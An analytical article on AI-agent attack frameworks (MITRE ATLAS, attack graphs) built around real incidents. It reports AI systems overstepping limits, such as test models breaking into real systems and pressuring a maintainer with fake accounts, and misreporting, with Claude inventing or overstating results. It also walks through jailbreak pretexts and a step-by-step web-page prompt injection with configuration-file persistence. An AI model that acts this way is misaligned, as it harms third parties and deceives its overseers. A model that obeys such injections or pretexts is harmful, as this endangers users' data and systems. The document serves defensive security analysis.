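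The security researcher Adnan Khan found the vulnerability and reported it privately to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act on the report until Khan published the finding on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong credential for npm, the public registry where developers download code packages. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked.

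On 17 February someone used that credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an independent AI agent. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying a blog post by grith.ai, puts downloads at about 4,000. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors. Cline published a clean version, revoked the credential and changed its release process to support publishing without a stored long-lived credential.

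Cline describes the intruder's addition as benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the package was unchanged. That description is generous, because users had not agreed to install a second agent with wide access to their computers, and the intruder could have published something much worse.

It is less certain that the chain started with a prompt injection. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan says the tests behind the finding ran on a copy of Cline's project. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder got the credential. An injected issue title is the most likely explanation because it offered a route to this credential, but the headline LWN repeated, that an issue title compromised 4,000 machines, states that inference as a fact.

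If the inference is right, the intruder had taken the credential before Cline removed the vulnerable jobs on 9 February. In that case, closing the entry point could not stop the release eight days later, because the attacker no longer needed the entry point or the model. Removing a step stops an attack only if the attacker still has to take that step. The promptware stages don't account well for a stolen credential that keeps working after the injected instructions are gone, though security teams have dealt with stolen credentials for decades.

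### The espionage campaign using Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented attack in which the model's user is the attacker. Anthropic says that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

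Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got round this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. They also divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking a credential. Each instance of Claude did its task without access to the wider plan.

Once jailbroken, Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. At one company it also created a hidden account for later access. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result.

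A jailbroken model has no special access to anyone else's network. To get in and move around, the group still relied on weaknesses that would have helped any intruder, such as a flaw in a public-facing application and credentials left in configuration files. Most of its tools were open-source programs that security testers already use. MITRE's ATT&CK lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the campaign, and only one, obtaining access to an AI system, mentions AI in its name. Lockheed Martin's 2011 stages fit this campaign better than they fit an attack on an email assistant, because the victim faced an ordinary intrusion carried out very quickly.

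The group also needed people to choose the targets, approve the move from scouting to exploitation, authorise the use of stolen credentials, decide what to take and check Claude's claims. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public.

Anthropic calls this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Claude's 80 to 90% share of the work supports that description if it refers to who did the work. It is weaker evidence that the attack could have proceeded without people, because people approved the moves from one stage to the next. The group may have kept those approvals out of caution, or because Claude's mistakes made them necessary. Anthropic's account doesn't establish which. If mistakes were the reason, a more reliable model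 could reduce the need for approvals.

The pretext worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing earlier detection of autonomous attacks. The individual requests looked harmless, so the evidence of an attack was the pattern across many requests, which was visible to Anthropic but not to the victims. The victims could still have stopped the chain by fixing the application flaw or protecting the credentials.

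All of this comes from Anthropic's account of the misuse of its own product. The company names no victims, and it could see only the part of the operation that went through Claude.

Anthropic later compared the campaign with other misuse in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the people behind these accounts, 69% used the model to develop tools such as malware before an attack. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement inside a network. The espionage group, GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more. The group stood out for the software it had built around the model, which let Claude carry the results of one stage into the next.

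That conclusion needs some care because the 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. Anthropic's risk score also includes a judgement of how much the model contributed, so a group that automated most of an operation was bound to score highly. Still, the comparison suggests that counting techniques is as poor a guide to danger as counting stages. The median account in the study would look fairly advanced if judged by the number of techniques it used, but most of its activity was preparation.

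### The Mexican breach and other cases from 2026

In October 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced an ATT&CK entry for a second campaign of this kind, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. From December 2025, an unidentified attacker asked Claude in Spanish to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft. The attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

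The jailbreak resembled the one in the espionage campaign. According to SC Media, the attacker presented the work as a search for bugs. Claude objected when the attacker later asked it to delete logs and command histories, which would make little sense in an honest test. The attacker overcame the objection by claiming to be doing authorised security research. The intrusions again depended on ordinary weaknesses, at least 20 according to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*.

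Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, so the figures for stolen data depend mainly on Gambit's account. At Gambit's request, the industrial security company Dragos also helped analyse the intrusion at the water utility serving Monterrey, examining more than 350 files and other traces. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes that part of the campaign as an attempted takeover. A Dragos analyst told the publication that the model had quickly made sense of an unfamiliar network, identified the industrial systems and begun developing plausible ways to reach them.

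Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial control systems, but make those systems more visible to someone already inside an office network. In the attack chain, the model helped with the step between breaking in and knowing what to attack. Malone estimates that this step takes a week to three months. If a model can do much of the work, defenders have less time to notice the intruder. The Monterrey case is consistent with this, although a failed attempt can't show how much time an attacker would save in a successful one.

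Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that the attacker behind the Mexican breach used ChatGPT as well as Claude. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes related activity in April and June 2026 in which attackers used several models to solve problems they ran into. Mexico Business News, citing Amazon's security analysts, reports that a Russian-speaking attacker used multiple commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries. An attacker with several models can take a refused request to another one, so a refusal breaks the chain only if every other model available to the attacker also refuses or can't do the job.

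### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and October 2026, AI developers and British government testers disclosed another kind of incident. Models attacked real systems during security tests, and no outside attacker had started the attacks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

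An adversary's kill chain describes these cases poorly. Nobody injected instructions into the context window or had to overcome a refusal, because attacking was the model's assigned task. The owners of the affected systems may have seen something like the later stages of an ordinary intrusion, but it began with a mistake in somebody's test set-up. It is still useful to ask what made each step possible. The model had an offensive task and a live connection, and it continued despite signs that its targets were real. Cutting the connection would have prevented the harm whatever the model concluded about them.

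Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' behaviour as well as the configuration mistake. It judged that behaviour misaligned because the models discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

The British case is harder to blame on a mistaken belief. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and cyber safeguards were off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful.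 Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may not show the same restraint when they think a situation is real.

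## MITRE ATLAS and other catalogues of attacks on AI

Stage models describe the general course of an attack. A catalogue lists the specific things attackers do, so that analysts working on different incidents can use the same name for the same behaviour. The best-known catalogue in network security is ATT&CK. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, compiles it from evidence of real intrusions. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is organised in the same way.

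ATT&CK sorts attacker behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's aim during part of an attack, such as getting passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. MITRE attaches documented examples of use, called procedures, to each technique. In October 2026 MITRE counted 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks.

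In both catalogues, a tactic is the attacker's reason for taking a step, and a technique is how the attacker carries it out. "Tactic" is an odd word for an aim, but the usage has stuck. *Just what are "tactics"?* objects that MITRE's definition, "short-term, tactical adversary goals during an attack", is circular and describes goals.

Tactics have no fixed order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the main contrast with Lockheed Martin's kill chain. An attacker's aims change during an operation, and a single intrusion may not include all of the tactics. MITRE displays the tactics as columns running from reconnaissance on the left to impact on the right, which is easy to mistake for a timeline. The columns can't be in chronological order, because ATLAS puts the preparation of an attack on a model in the thirteenth of its sixteen columns, well to the right of initial access.

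### How ATLAS adapts the scheme

MITRE dates the ATLAS collection to October 2020, when it was called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. The ATLAS website opened in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE imported 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The other two, now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a copy to practise on.

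The oldest case studies mostly concern models that classify things, such as malware detectors and face recognition systems. They show why ATLAS separates an attacker's aims (tactics) from methods (techniques), because one technique, fooling a model with a misleading input, appears under three tactics. Disguising malicious network traffic so that a detector passed it as harmless, as researchers did in one case, was defense evasion. Tax fraudsters fooled a face recognition check with a video made from a victim's photograph, which was initial access because it let them into the tax system. When researchers made a translation service produce errors, the tactic was impact because the errors were themselves the harm.

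ATLAS has 16 tactics today and had 16 in 2021, but the number fell in between. ATT&CK had 14 tactics for company networks in 2021, and MITRE had evidently imported all of them into ATLAS, including lateral movement. It must have dropped several afterwards, because the current entries for privilege escalation and credential access date from October 2023, command and control from April 2024, and lateral movement from October 2025. The version that MITRE released in September 2025 had 15 tactics, so descriptions of ATLAS based on it will wrongly omit lateral movement.

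The tactics came back in an order that fits the way AI products developed. Lateral movement matters little for an image classifier that only returns a label, but a great deal for an agent connected to a mailbox and a company's code. According to the new entry, agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

Some of the older definitions in ATLAS no longer fit the techniques listed under them. ATLAS defines defense evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but MITRE also lists jailbreaks and web addresses that deceive a person under it. ATLAS and ATT&CK have also begun to diverge. MITRE split defense evasion in ATT&CK in April 2026, but ATLAS still had it as a single tactic in July.

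### The July 2026 data

The July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026) contains 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, by a count of its entries, up from 66 and 46 in September 2025. Its case studies are numbered up to 67, while the September version had 33. The growth partly reflects greater cataloguing effort. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases, so any count goes out of date quickly.

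Each technique has two labels that help readers narrow the list. The platform label shows the kind of system the technique applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or the surrounding enterprise. The maturity label shows how strong the evidence is that the technique works. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

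ATLAS also lists mitigations and links each one to the techniques it addresses, with a sentence of explanation. For example, MITRE recommends separating an agent's components so that an attacker who controls one can't use its tools to reach the others.

ATLAS records attack sequences in its case studies. Each case study is a numbered list of steps, and each step includes a technique, the tactic it served, a description of what happened and a link to the next step. This format is more flexible than a kill chain because an attack can return to the same tactic several times or skip most tactics.

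MITRE labels each case as an incident or an exercise. Of the 26 cases numbered 42 to 67, 7 are incidents and 19 are demonstrations by researchers, so the sample has much the same bias as Brodt and colleagues' survey. Some of the incidents also failed as attacks on AI. One is prototype malware containing an injection meant to fool AI malware detectors, but the injection didn't work on the models that the security company Check Point tested.

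### One OpenClaw attack, step by step

OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline intruder installed on users' machines, is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps. It was called ClawdBot until early 2026. Researchers published four attacks on it between 25 January and 3 February 2026, and MITRE (2026) released an investigation of all four on 9 February, six days after the last was published. By contrast, EchoLeak entered ATLAS only in June 2026, a year after Microsoft published its advisory.

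In the longest of the four cases, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer turned OpenClaw into a remotely controlled agent by getting it to read a web page. MITRE divides the attack into 18 steps, numbered from 0.

| Steps | What happened | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The researchers found OpenClaw's configuration files in its public code and copied them | reconnaissance, resource development |
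| 2–3 | They identified the markers that OpenClaw uses to separate parts of its context window | discovery |
| 4–7 | They wrote two sets of instructions, registered a web domain, and put the instructions and a script on the site | resource development |
| 8 | The victim mistook the site for a genuine OpenClaw page | defense evasion |
| 9 | The victim asked OpenClaw to summarise the site, and OpenClaw fetched the hostile text | initial access |
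| 10 | The model followed the instructions in the text | execution |
| 11 | Text imitating the model's own reasoning got past its safety training | defense evasion |
| 12 | OpenClaw ran the script | execution |
| 13 | The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw loads with its system instructions | persistence |
| 14 | The victim used OpenClaw again, and the model followed the added instructions | execution |
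| 15 | The added instructions were now in every new conversation, waiting for the victim's greeting | persistence |
| 16 | OpenClaw fetched commands from the researchers' server and carried them out | command and control |
| 17 | The victim could no longer trust the agent | impact |

Nearly half of the steps came before the victim did anything. The promptware chain puts reconnaissance after entry, but the researchers could do their discovery early because OpenClaw's code is public. The attack then had three execution steps, and a model with one execution stage would have to merge them or leave some out.

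The hostile text reaching the model and the model following it are separate events in steps 9 and 10. Brodt and colleagues do not separate the two in their stages.

The steps also show where a defender could have intervened without improving the model. Step 13 is an ordinary change to a file. If the agent's software had blocked scripts from altering that file, the injection would still have worked once, but the researchers could not have used this method to keep control in later conversations. In its February investigation, MITRE listed changes to an agent's configuration among the most common techniques in the four cases, but described the mitigation as "still under investigation". By July, it had linked the technique to a mitigation that involves testing for unauthorised changes and then improving access controls, change approval and monitoring.

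The coded steps don't record how many attempts the researchers needed, how often the final version worked, or whether the jailbreak at step 11 was necessary. The model might have run a script that looked like routine setup even without the jailbreak.

The links between steps also don't show which steps an attacker had to complete before going on to the next. MITRE connects all 18 steps in a straight line, so writing the instructions "leads to" registering the domain, even though the researchers could have registered the domain first. The same kind of link connects steps 13 and 14, but OpenClaw could not have followed the added instructions at step 14 if the researchers had not changed the file at step 13.

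### Steps that did not happen

MITRE codes some steps that were only possibilities. In another of the OpenClaw cases, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of the assistant's control pages exposed on the public internet. Some had no login, and a configuration mistake let O'Reilly bypass the login on others. O'Reilly found stored credentials for other services and got the assistant to run commands. MITRE codes this as ten steps, but the last three, which include stealing private conversations and impersonating users, are things the researcher "could have" done. MITRE also labels one step an indirect injection, though O'Reilly typed the instructions directly into the assistant's control page.

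A reader can easily spot both problems in the written descriptions, but someone who counts techniques across the whole file by computer would miss them and record an exfiltration that never took place.

MITRE's record of a July 2025 case contains a more serious error. An intruder added code to Amazon's Q coding assistant that was meant to start an agent and have it delete the user's files and cloud resources. The altered version reached users, but Amazon said a syntax error kept the code from running. MITRE includes Amazon's statement in its summary of the case but says in the final coded step that the agent deleted the files and resources.

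The figures in the OpenClaw investigation need similar care. O'Reilly also published a skill, an add-on that gives the agent new abilities, with hostile instructions inside. MITRE's investigation reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. But according to the July data, O'Reilly had used a script to inflate the count so that the skill would look trustworthy, and recorded 16 users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. Sixteen users would still be alarming if the skill had been malicious.

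MITRE looked for priorities by graphing the pathways that the four cases shared. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) wrote that the team had "deduced chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The most common were prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing the agent's configuration.

A technique is a chokepoint, where a defender can stop every attack, only if every attack has to use it. In the July data, no technique appears in all four cases. Prompt injection appears in three. In the fourth, the victim clicked a link and a script in the browser stole the token that controlled OpenClaw, then used it to turn off the agent's safety confirmations and run commands on the computer. This attack didn't require the model to process any text or follow any instructions, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection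 would not have stopped it. Four published demonstrations are also too few to establish what attackers in general rely on.

### Attack Flow

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with companies, has a separate format for recording how the steps of an attack connect. The center's *Attack Flow v3* (2022) explains that the format exists because defenders usually track attacker behaviour one action at a time, while attackers use several in sequence.

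An attack flow is a diagram with three main kinds of block. Actions are the techniques the attacker used. Conditions are facts that must hold before an action can work, or that become true because of it. Operators join branches to show whether the attacker needed both or whether either would have been enough. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) announced version 4 in *Attack Flow* on 30 July. This version works with ATLAS techniques as well as ATT&CK ones.

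This would fix part of the problem with showing the HiddenLayer case as a straight line. An analyst could draw writing the instructions and registering the domain as parallel branches that both had to be finished before the site was ready. One condition could show that the victim had to trust the site, and another that the victim had to greet the agent before it would fetch new commands. The diagram would then include the two points where the attack depended on the victim. MITRE's coding mentions one of them only in a description.

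Analysts can also tag each part of a flow to show whether anyone detected it and whether the organisation has patched the weakness. Cunningham and Robbins argue that a bare list of techniques makes it hard to see what enabled the next step or where a defender could have interrupted it. Their format can record that information, but someone still has to find it. For example, if the original report omits whether the agent asked for approval, an analyst can't confidently include that condition in the flow.

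The new version automates some of this work. Software can now draft a flow from a report, and a machine-learning model trained on threat reports and detection data suggests ATT&CK techniques that often occur together with those already in the diagram. A suggestion may point an analyst to a step that nobody had noticed, but it may also add one that is typical of such attacks and didn't happen in this one. The Amazon Q case shows how easily such an error gets into a published record. Cunningham and Robbins tell analysts to check the result against the source material.

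An attack flow normally describes one attack. Finding all the routes an attacker could take through a particular system requires an attack graph, which starts from the system's connections and permissions.

### OWASP, NIST and PIAtlas

Other bodies sort attacks on AI differently. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, publishes a Top 10 for language-model applications and another for agentic applications. These are lists of risks, such as hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of the language-model list since 2023.

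A list of ten risks is easy to remember and to use as a checklist when designing a product, but one attack can involve several of them. The HiddenLayer attack hijacked the agent's goals, misused a tool and poisoned later conversations. The list doesn't show that the hijacking made the other two possible. A team that assigned the three risks to different people might never discuss the connection.

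The US standards agency NIST publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. It separates predictive from generative systems and classifies attacks by criteria such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the model. This suits research on models, where it matters a lot whether an attacker can inspect a model's internals or only send it questions. The taxonomy is less useful for reconstructing an incident like the Cline release, in which the decisive step relied on a store of files shared between two automated jobs.

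PIAtlas, the taxonomy in *SoK*, covers a much narrower subject in more detail. It sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes correspond to features of the text that an attacker can change while asking for the same thing: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable the text is to a filter, the reason given for complying, the situation described, and the form of response requested. The taxonomy doesn't cover how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, or how the attacker found the wording.

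PIAtlas puts a hostile email and a poisoned memory in the same class if their texts work in the same way. ATLAS would separate them because the attacker reached the model by different routes. PIAtlas would probably class the HiddenLayer web page as a text that imitates a more trusted source, but it has no class for the domain, the script or the changed file. In effect, it covers only step 10 of the 18, though in detail.

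That narrow focus is useful for testing defences against injection. *SoK* combines 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labels thousands of them. Widely used benchmarks for agents cover only part of the range of attacks, and people who adapted their attacks to a live defence in a competition favoured kinds of text that the benchmarks undersample. A product could therefore do well on a standard benchmark because the benchmark includes too few of the injections that attackers prefer.

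*SoK* also compares 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and finds that those from NIST, OWASP and MITRE share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Some of these differences are reasonable, because a product designer and an incident investigator need different things. But figures from different schemes can rarely be combined or compared. For example, one company's report that it covers nine of OWASP's ten risks can't be compared with another's report that it covers most ATLAS techniques.

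### What a catalogue cannot give

None of these catalogues gives the likelihood of an attack. The OpenClaw investigation treats maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", but the maturity label records only the best evidence that a technique has worked somewhere. A single incident is enough for "realized". In the July data, searching for useful information in preprints is "demonstrated", while searching in journals and conference proceedings is "feasible", a lower level. Reading a conference paper is no harder than reading a preprint, so the difference presumably comes from which cases MITRE happens to have collected.

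Measurements of how common attacks are come from sources other than the catalogues. *SoK* cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 prompt injections, or roughly one for every 100,000 addresses. In the public competitions included in its collection, about 2% of distinct attack submissions achieved their goal. Neither number is the chance that a particular assistant will be successfully attacked, because an attacker who can email the assistant doesn't have to wait for it to visit a page containing an injection, and an attacker who fails can try again.

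ATLAS also has no fields for how much effort an attack takes. In the HiddenLayer case, registering a domain and writing instructions that reliably fool the model each count as one step, though anyone can register a domain in minutes and writing the instructions takes skill. Nassi and colleagues did score equipment, expertise and preparation time when they rated the calendar attacks. ATLAS also doesn't record what defenders give up by adopting a mitigation. Requiring a person to approve every action is effective against many techniques, but it would make an assistant like OpenClaw nearly pointless.

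The links between mitigations and techniques have a similar limit. MITRE writes that validation "can prevent" attackers from carrying out prompt injections, but does not estimate how often it does. Even in ordinary network security, where defenders have used ATT&CK for years, matching a control to a technique shows rather little about how well the control works. A study of 144 Windows detection rules, summarized in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, concluded that mapping rules to ATT&CK does not reveal how deep or how good the detection is. A rule may catch one way of carrying out a technique and miss several others, but the chart still marks the technique as covered.

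A catalogue also can't show whether a step is possible in a particular system. Cline's developers could have learned from ATLAS that attackers inject instructions into agents and steal credentials, but they would have had to inspect their own build system to learn that injected instructions would lead to stolen credentials.

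## Attack graphs for AI agents

A kill chain describes the usual course of an attack on many systems of the same kind, while an attack graph shows every route by which an attacker could reach a given goal in one particular system. A graph of Cline's build system could have shown the likely route from a hostile problem report to the stolen credential only if it included the shared file store.

An attack graph includes alternative routes, so it also helps a defender tell whether blocking a step would stop an attacker or only make them take another route.

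### From attack trees to automated graphs

The simplest attack graph is the attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains it with the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are ways to do so, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. These are OR conditions, because any one of them is enough. To overhear the combination, a thief has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. These are AND conditions, because the thief needs both.

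An analyst can then assign a cost to each action. A set of OR conditions costs as much as its cheapest member, and a set of AND conditions costs the sum of its members. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Raising that person's salary might increase the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief could switch to threats.

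An attack tree includes only the attacks somebody thought of, so Schneier advises passing it to another person to add more. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) reports that teams testing networks drew much larger diagrams, sometimes on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards, and considers this impractical beyond about a hundred nodes.

Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) used a model checker to generate attack graphs automatically in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. A model checker is a program that explores the states a system can reach and looks for any that break a stated rule. Their test network had two computers behind a firewall, and the intruder had four possible attacks. The rule was that the intruder must never gain full control of the database computer without setting off an alarm. In about five seconds, the program produced a graph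 of all the ways to break this rule.

The researchers then looked for attacks the intruder needed. For three of the four attacks, preventing that attack alone kept the intruder from controlling the database computer. If the fourth was prevented, the intruder could still take control but would trigger the alarm.

The graphs grew quickly, though. After the researchers added two computers, four attacks, and some weaknesses and firewall settings, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections and took two hours to build.

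### How MulVAL finds routes

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoids much of this growth by working with facts and rules instead of complete network states. A fact might be that a web server runs a program with a known flaw, or that the internet can reach that server. A rule gives the consequence of several facts together. For example, if a program has a flaw that an outsider can exploit, and the attacker can reach the program over the network, the attacker can run code with the program's permissions.

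That conclusion becomes a new fact, which may satisfy a condition in another rule. MulVAL repeats this until nothing new follows, then compares what the attacker can access with what the administrator's policy permits. In one example, an attacker on the internet wants a project plan stored on a workstation:

1. The web server has an exploitable flaw and the internet can reach it, so the attacker can take control of the web server.
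2. The web server can contact the file server, which also has an exploitable flaw, so the attacker can take control of the file server.
3. The workstation runs programs stored on the file server, so the attacker can alter those programs.
4. A user runs an altered program, and the attacker can now read the plan.

None of these steps exploits a flaw in the workstation. Someone who checked that machine alone could miss the danger.

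In MulVAL, AND joins the conditions within a rule, as in step 2, where the attacker needs both control of the web server and a flaw in the file server. OR applies when several rules lead to the same conclusion. A cut is a set of conditions whose removal closes every route to the goal, and it is minimal if leaving out any member would reopen a route. Sheyner and colleagues proved that finding the smallest possible cut can be very slow in a large graph, but a program can find a minimal one fairly quickly.

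Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one let an outsider in. The other three required access to the machine, which only trusted users had. After patching the flaw that outsiders could use, the administrators could meet their security policy without fixing the others, which would have required a reboot.

MulVAL is fast because it assumes that attackers never lose anything they have gained, so it doesn't need to examine every order in which they might act. It analysed a simulated network of 2,000 computers in about 16 seconds. Its original rules did not cover flaws that only expose information, because the vulnerability database didn't specify what an attacker would learn. For an AI assistant, exposed information is often the main harm, so anyone adapting MulVAL has to add rules for these flaws.

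### The lethal trifecta as a graph

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions behind EchoLeak: untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. These are AND conditions because the theft needs all three.

Suppose an assistant reads email from strangers and documents that outsiders share with its owner. It can also open private files and send email, and it has no other way to contact the outside world. The graph for a data leak is then:

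leak = (email OR shared documents) AND private files AND sending email

There are two routes to a leak, one for each entry point.

| What the owner removes | Route through email | Route through shared documents |
|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' email | closed | open |
| Reading outsiders' documents | open | closed |
| Both entry points | closed | closed |
| Access to private files | closed | closed |
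| Sending email | closed | closed |

The graph has three minimal cuts, each of which blocks both attack routes: removing the assistant's ability to send email, removing its access to private files, or closing both entry points. Closing only one entry point leaves the other route open. Which of these is easiest to give up depends on what the assistant is for.

An assistant may offer an attacker more than one way out. If the same assistant can open web pages, the attacker can put stolen data in a web address and have the assistant visit it, as happened in ShadowLeak. Web pages are also a third way in, so three ways in and two ways out now make six routes. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would still leave three of them. Willison points out that a single tool can supply all three conditions. For example, a GitHub connector could read public problem reports, open private code and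 publish changes that included that code.

In June 2025, Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent to the attacker. People who connect tools from different sources don't get this protection, because no single vendor controls the combination.

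The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete files can work without access to private data or a way to send data out, so removing either would not prevent it. A defender worried about deletion needs another graph with deletion as the goal.

### ATAG

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL for applications in which several agents work together. It adds facts about which agent receives the user's request, which one produces the final output, what tools each has, and which agents contact outside services. It also adds facts about how agents pass data to one another, directly or through shared storage, and which safeguards are missing.

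They also had to replace MulVAL's source of known flaws. In an ordinary network, a scanner can match the software on a machine to entries in a public vulnerability database. No equivalent existed for language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. Each record links an attack to the version of the model it worked on and lists its OWASP and ATLAS categories, the tools involved, the harm and, where available, the success rate. In one record, an attack through a poisoned document store succeeded 64% of the time against a version of Llama 3.

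The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the researchers' own tests. Having barely more than one record per version matters because a rule that depends on a record of an attack produces no conclusion when that record is missing. An untested model therefore looks as safe as one that resisted every attack.

Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on two applications, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In the first, a trip planner, one agent reads the traveller's request, the next researches the destination online, and the last writes an itinerary. The attacker adds text to the request, and this text sends the research agent to a hostile website. Hidden text on the site recommends a place the attacker chose, and the itinerary then lists it as a good restaurant.

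The resulting graph has a single route with three steps: injection into the first agent, misuse of the second agent's web access, and misinformation from the third. Removing any condition on that route, for example by adding an input filter to the first agent, would leave no route in the graph.

That reassurance would be mistaken, because the research agent reads the open web. If an attacker's page appeared in its search results, the hostile text would reach it without going through the first agent. The published rules omit this route because they treat the research agent as vulnerable only if the agent before it is open to injection.

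The second application answers important email. One agent coordinates four others, which fetch messages, categorise them, judge their urgency and draft replies. The attacker first sends an email that gets the categorising agent to reveal its instructions, and the drafting agent includes them in its reply. A second email, disguised as urgent work, gets the drafting agent to search the mailbox for sensitive messages and send back their senders, subjects and opening words.

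This graph also shows how a flaw can travel between agents, and includes two harmful outcomes, leaked instructions and leaked mail. But its AND conditions don't quite match the attack. The rule for leaking mail requires the drafting agent to be vulnerable to leaking instructions too. Those instructions helped the attacker understand the application, but an attacker who guessed correctly could have sent the second email straight away. Preventing the first leak therefore blocks the mail leak in the graph, but probably not in the application. The rules also omit the requirement that the application rate the email as important enough to answer.

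Gandhi and colleagues note that users can add rules, but the two examples show why the logic needs to be right. A missing route or an unnecessary AND condition can make a system look safer than it is. Leaving out a real condition can hide a place to stop the attack.

The researchers concluded that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated and treated this as validation. This is weak evidence because they designed the attacks, described the applications and wrote rules to match the attacks' steps. A stronger test would compare the routes ATAG finds in an unfamiliar application with those found by independent testers. The case studies also don't report whether removing a condition stopped the real attack, and the larger application had only five agents. The published version (Gandhi, Tayouri and colleagues, 2026) covers three applications.

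ATAG uses MulVAL's logic to generate attack graphs that describe language-model agents. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, instead presents ATAG as an example of using such agents to generate attack graphs, which can make it sound more automated than it is.

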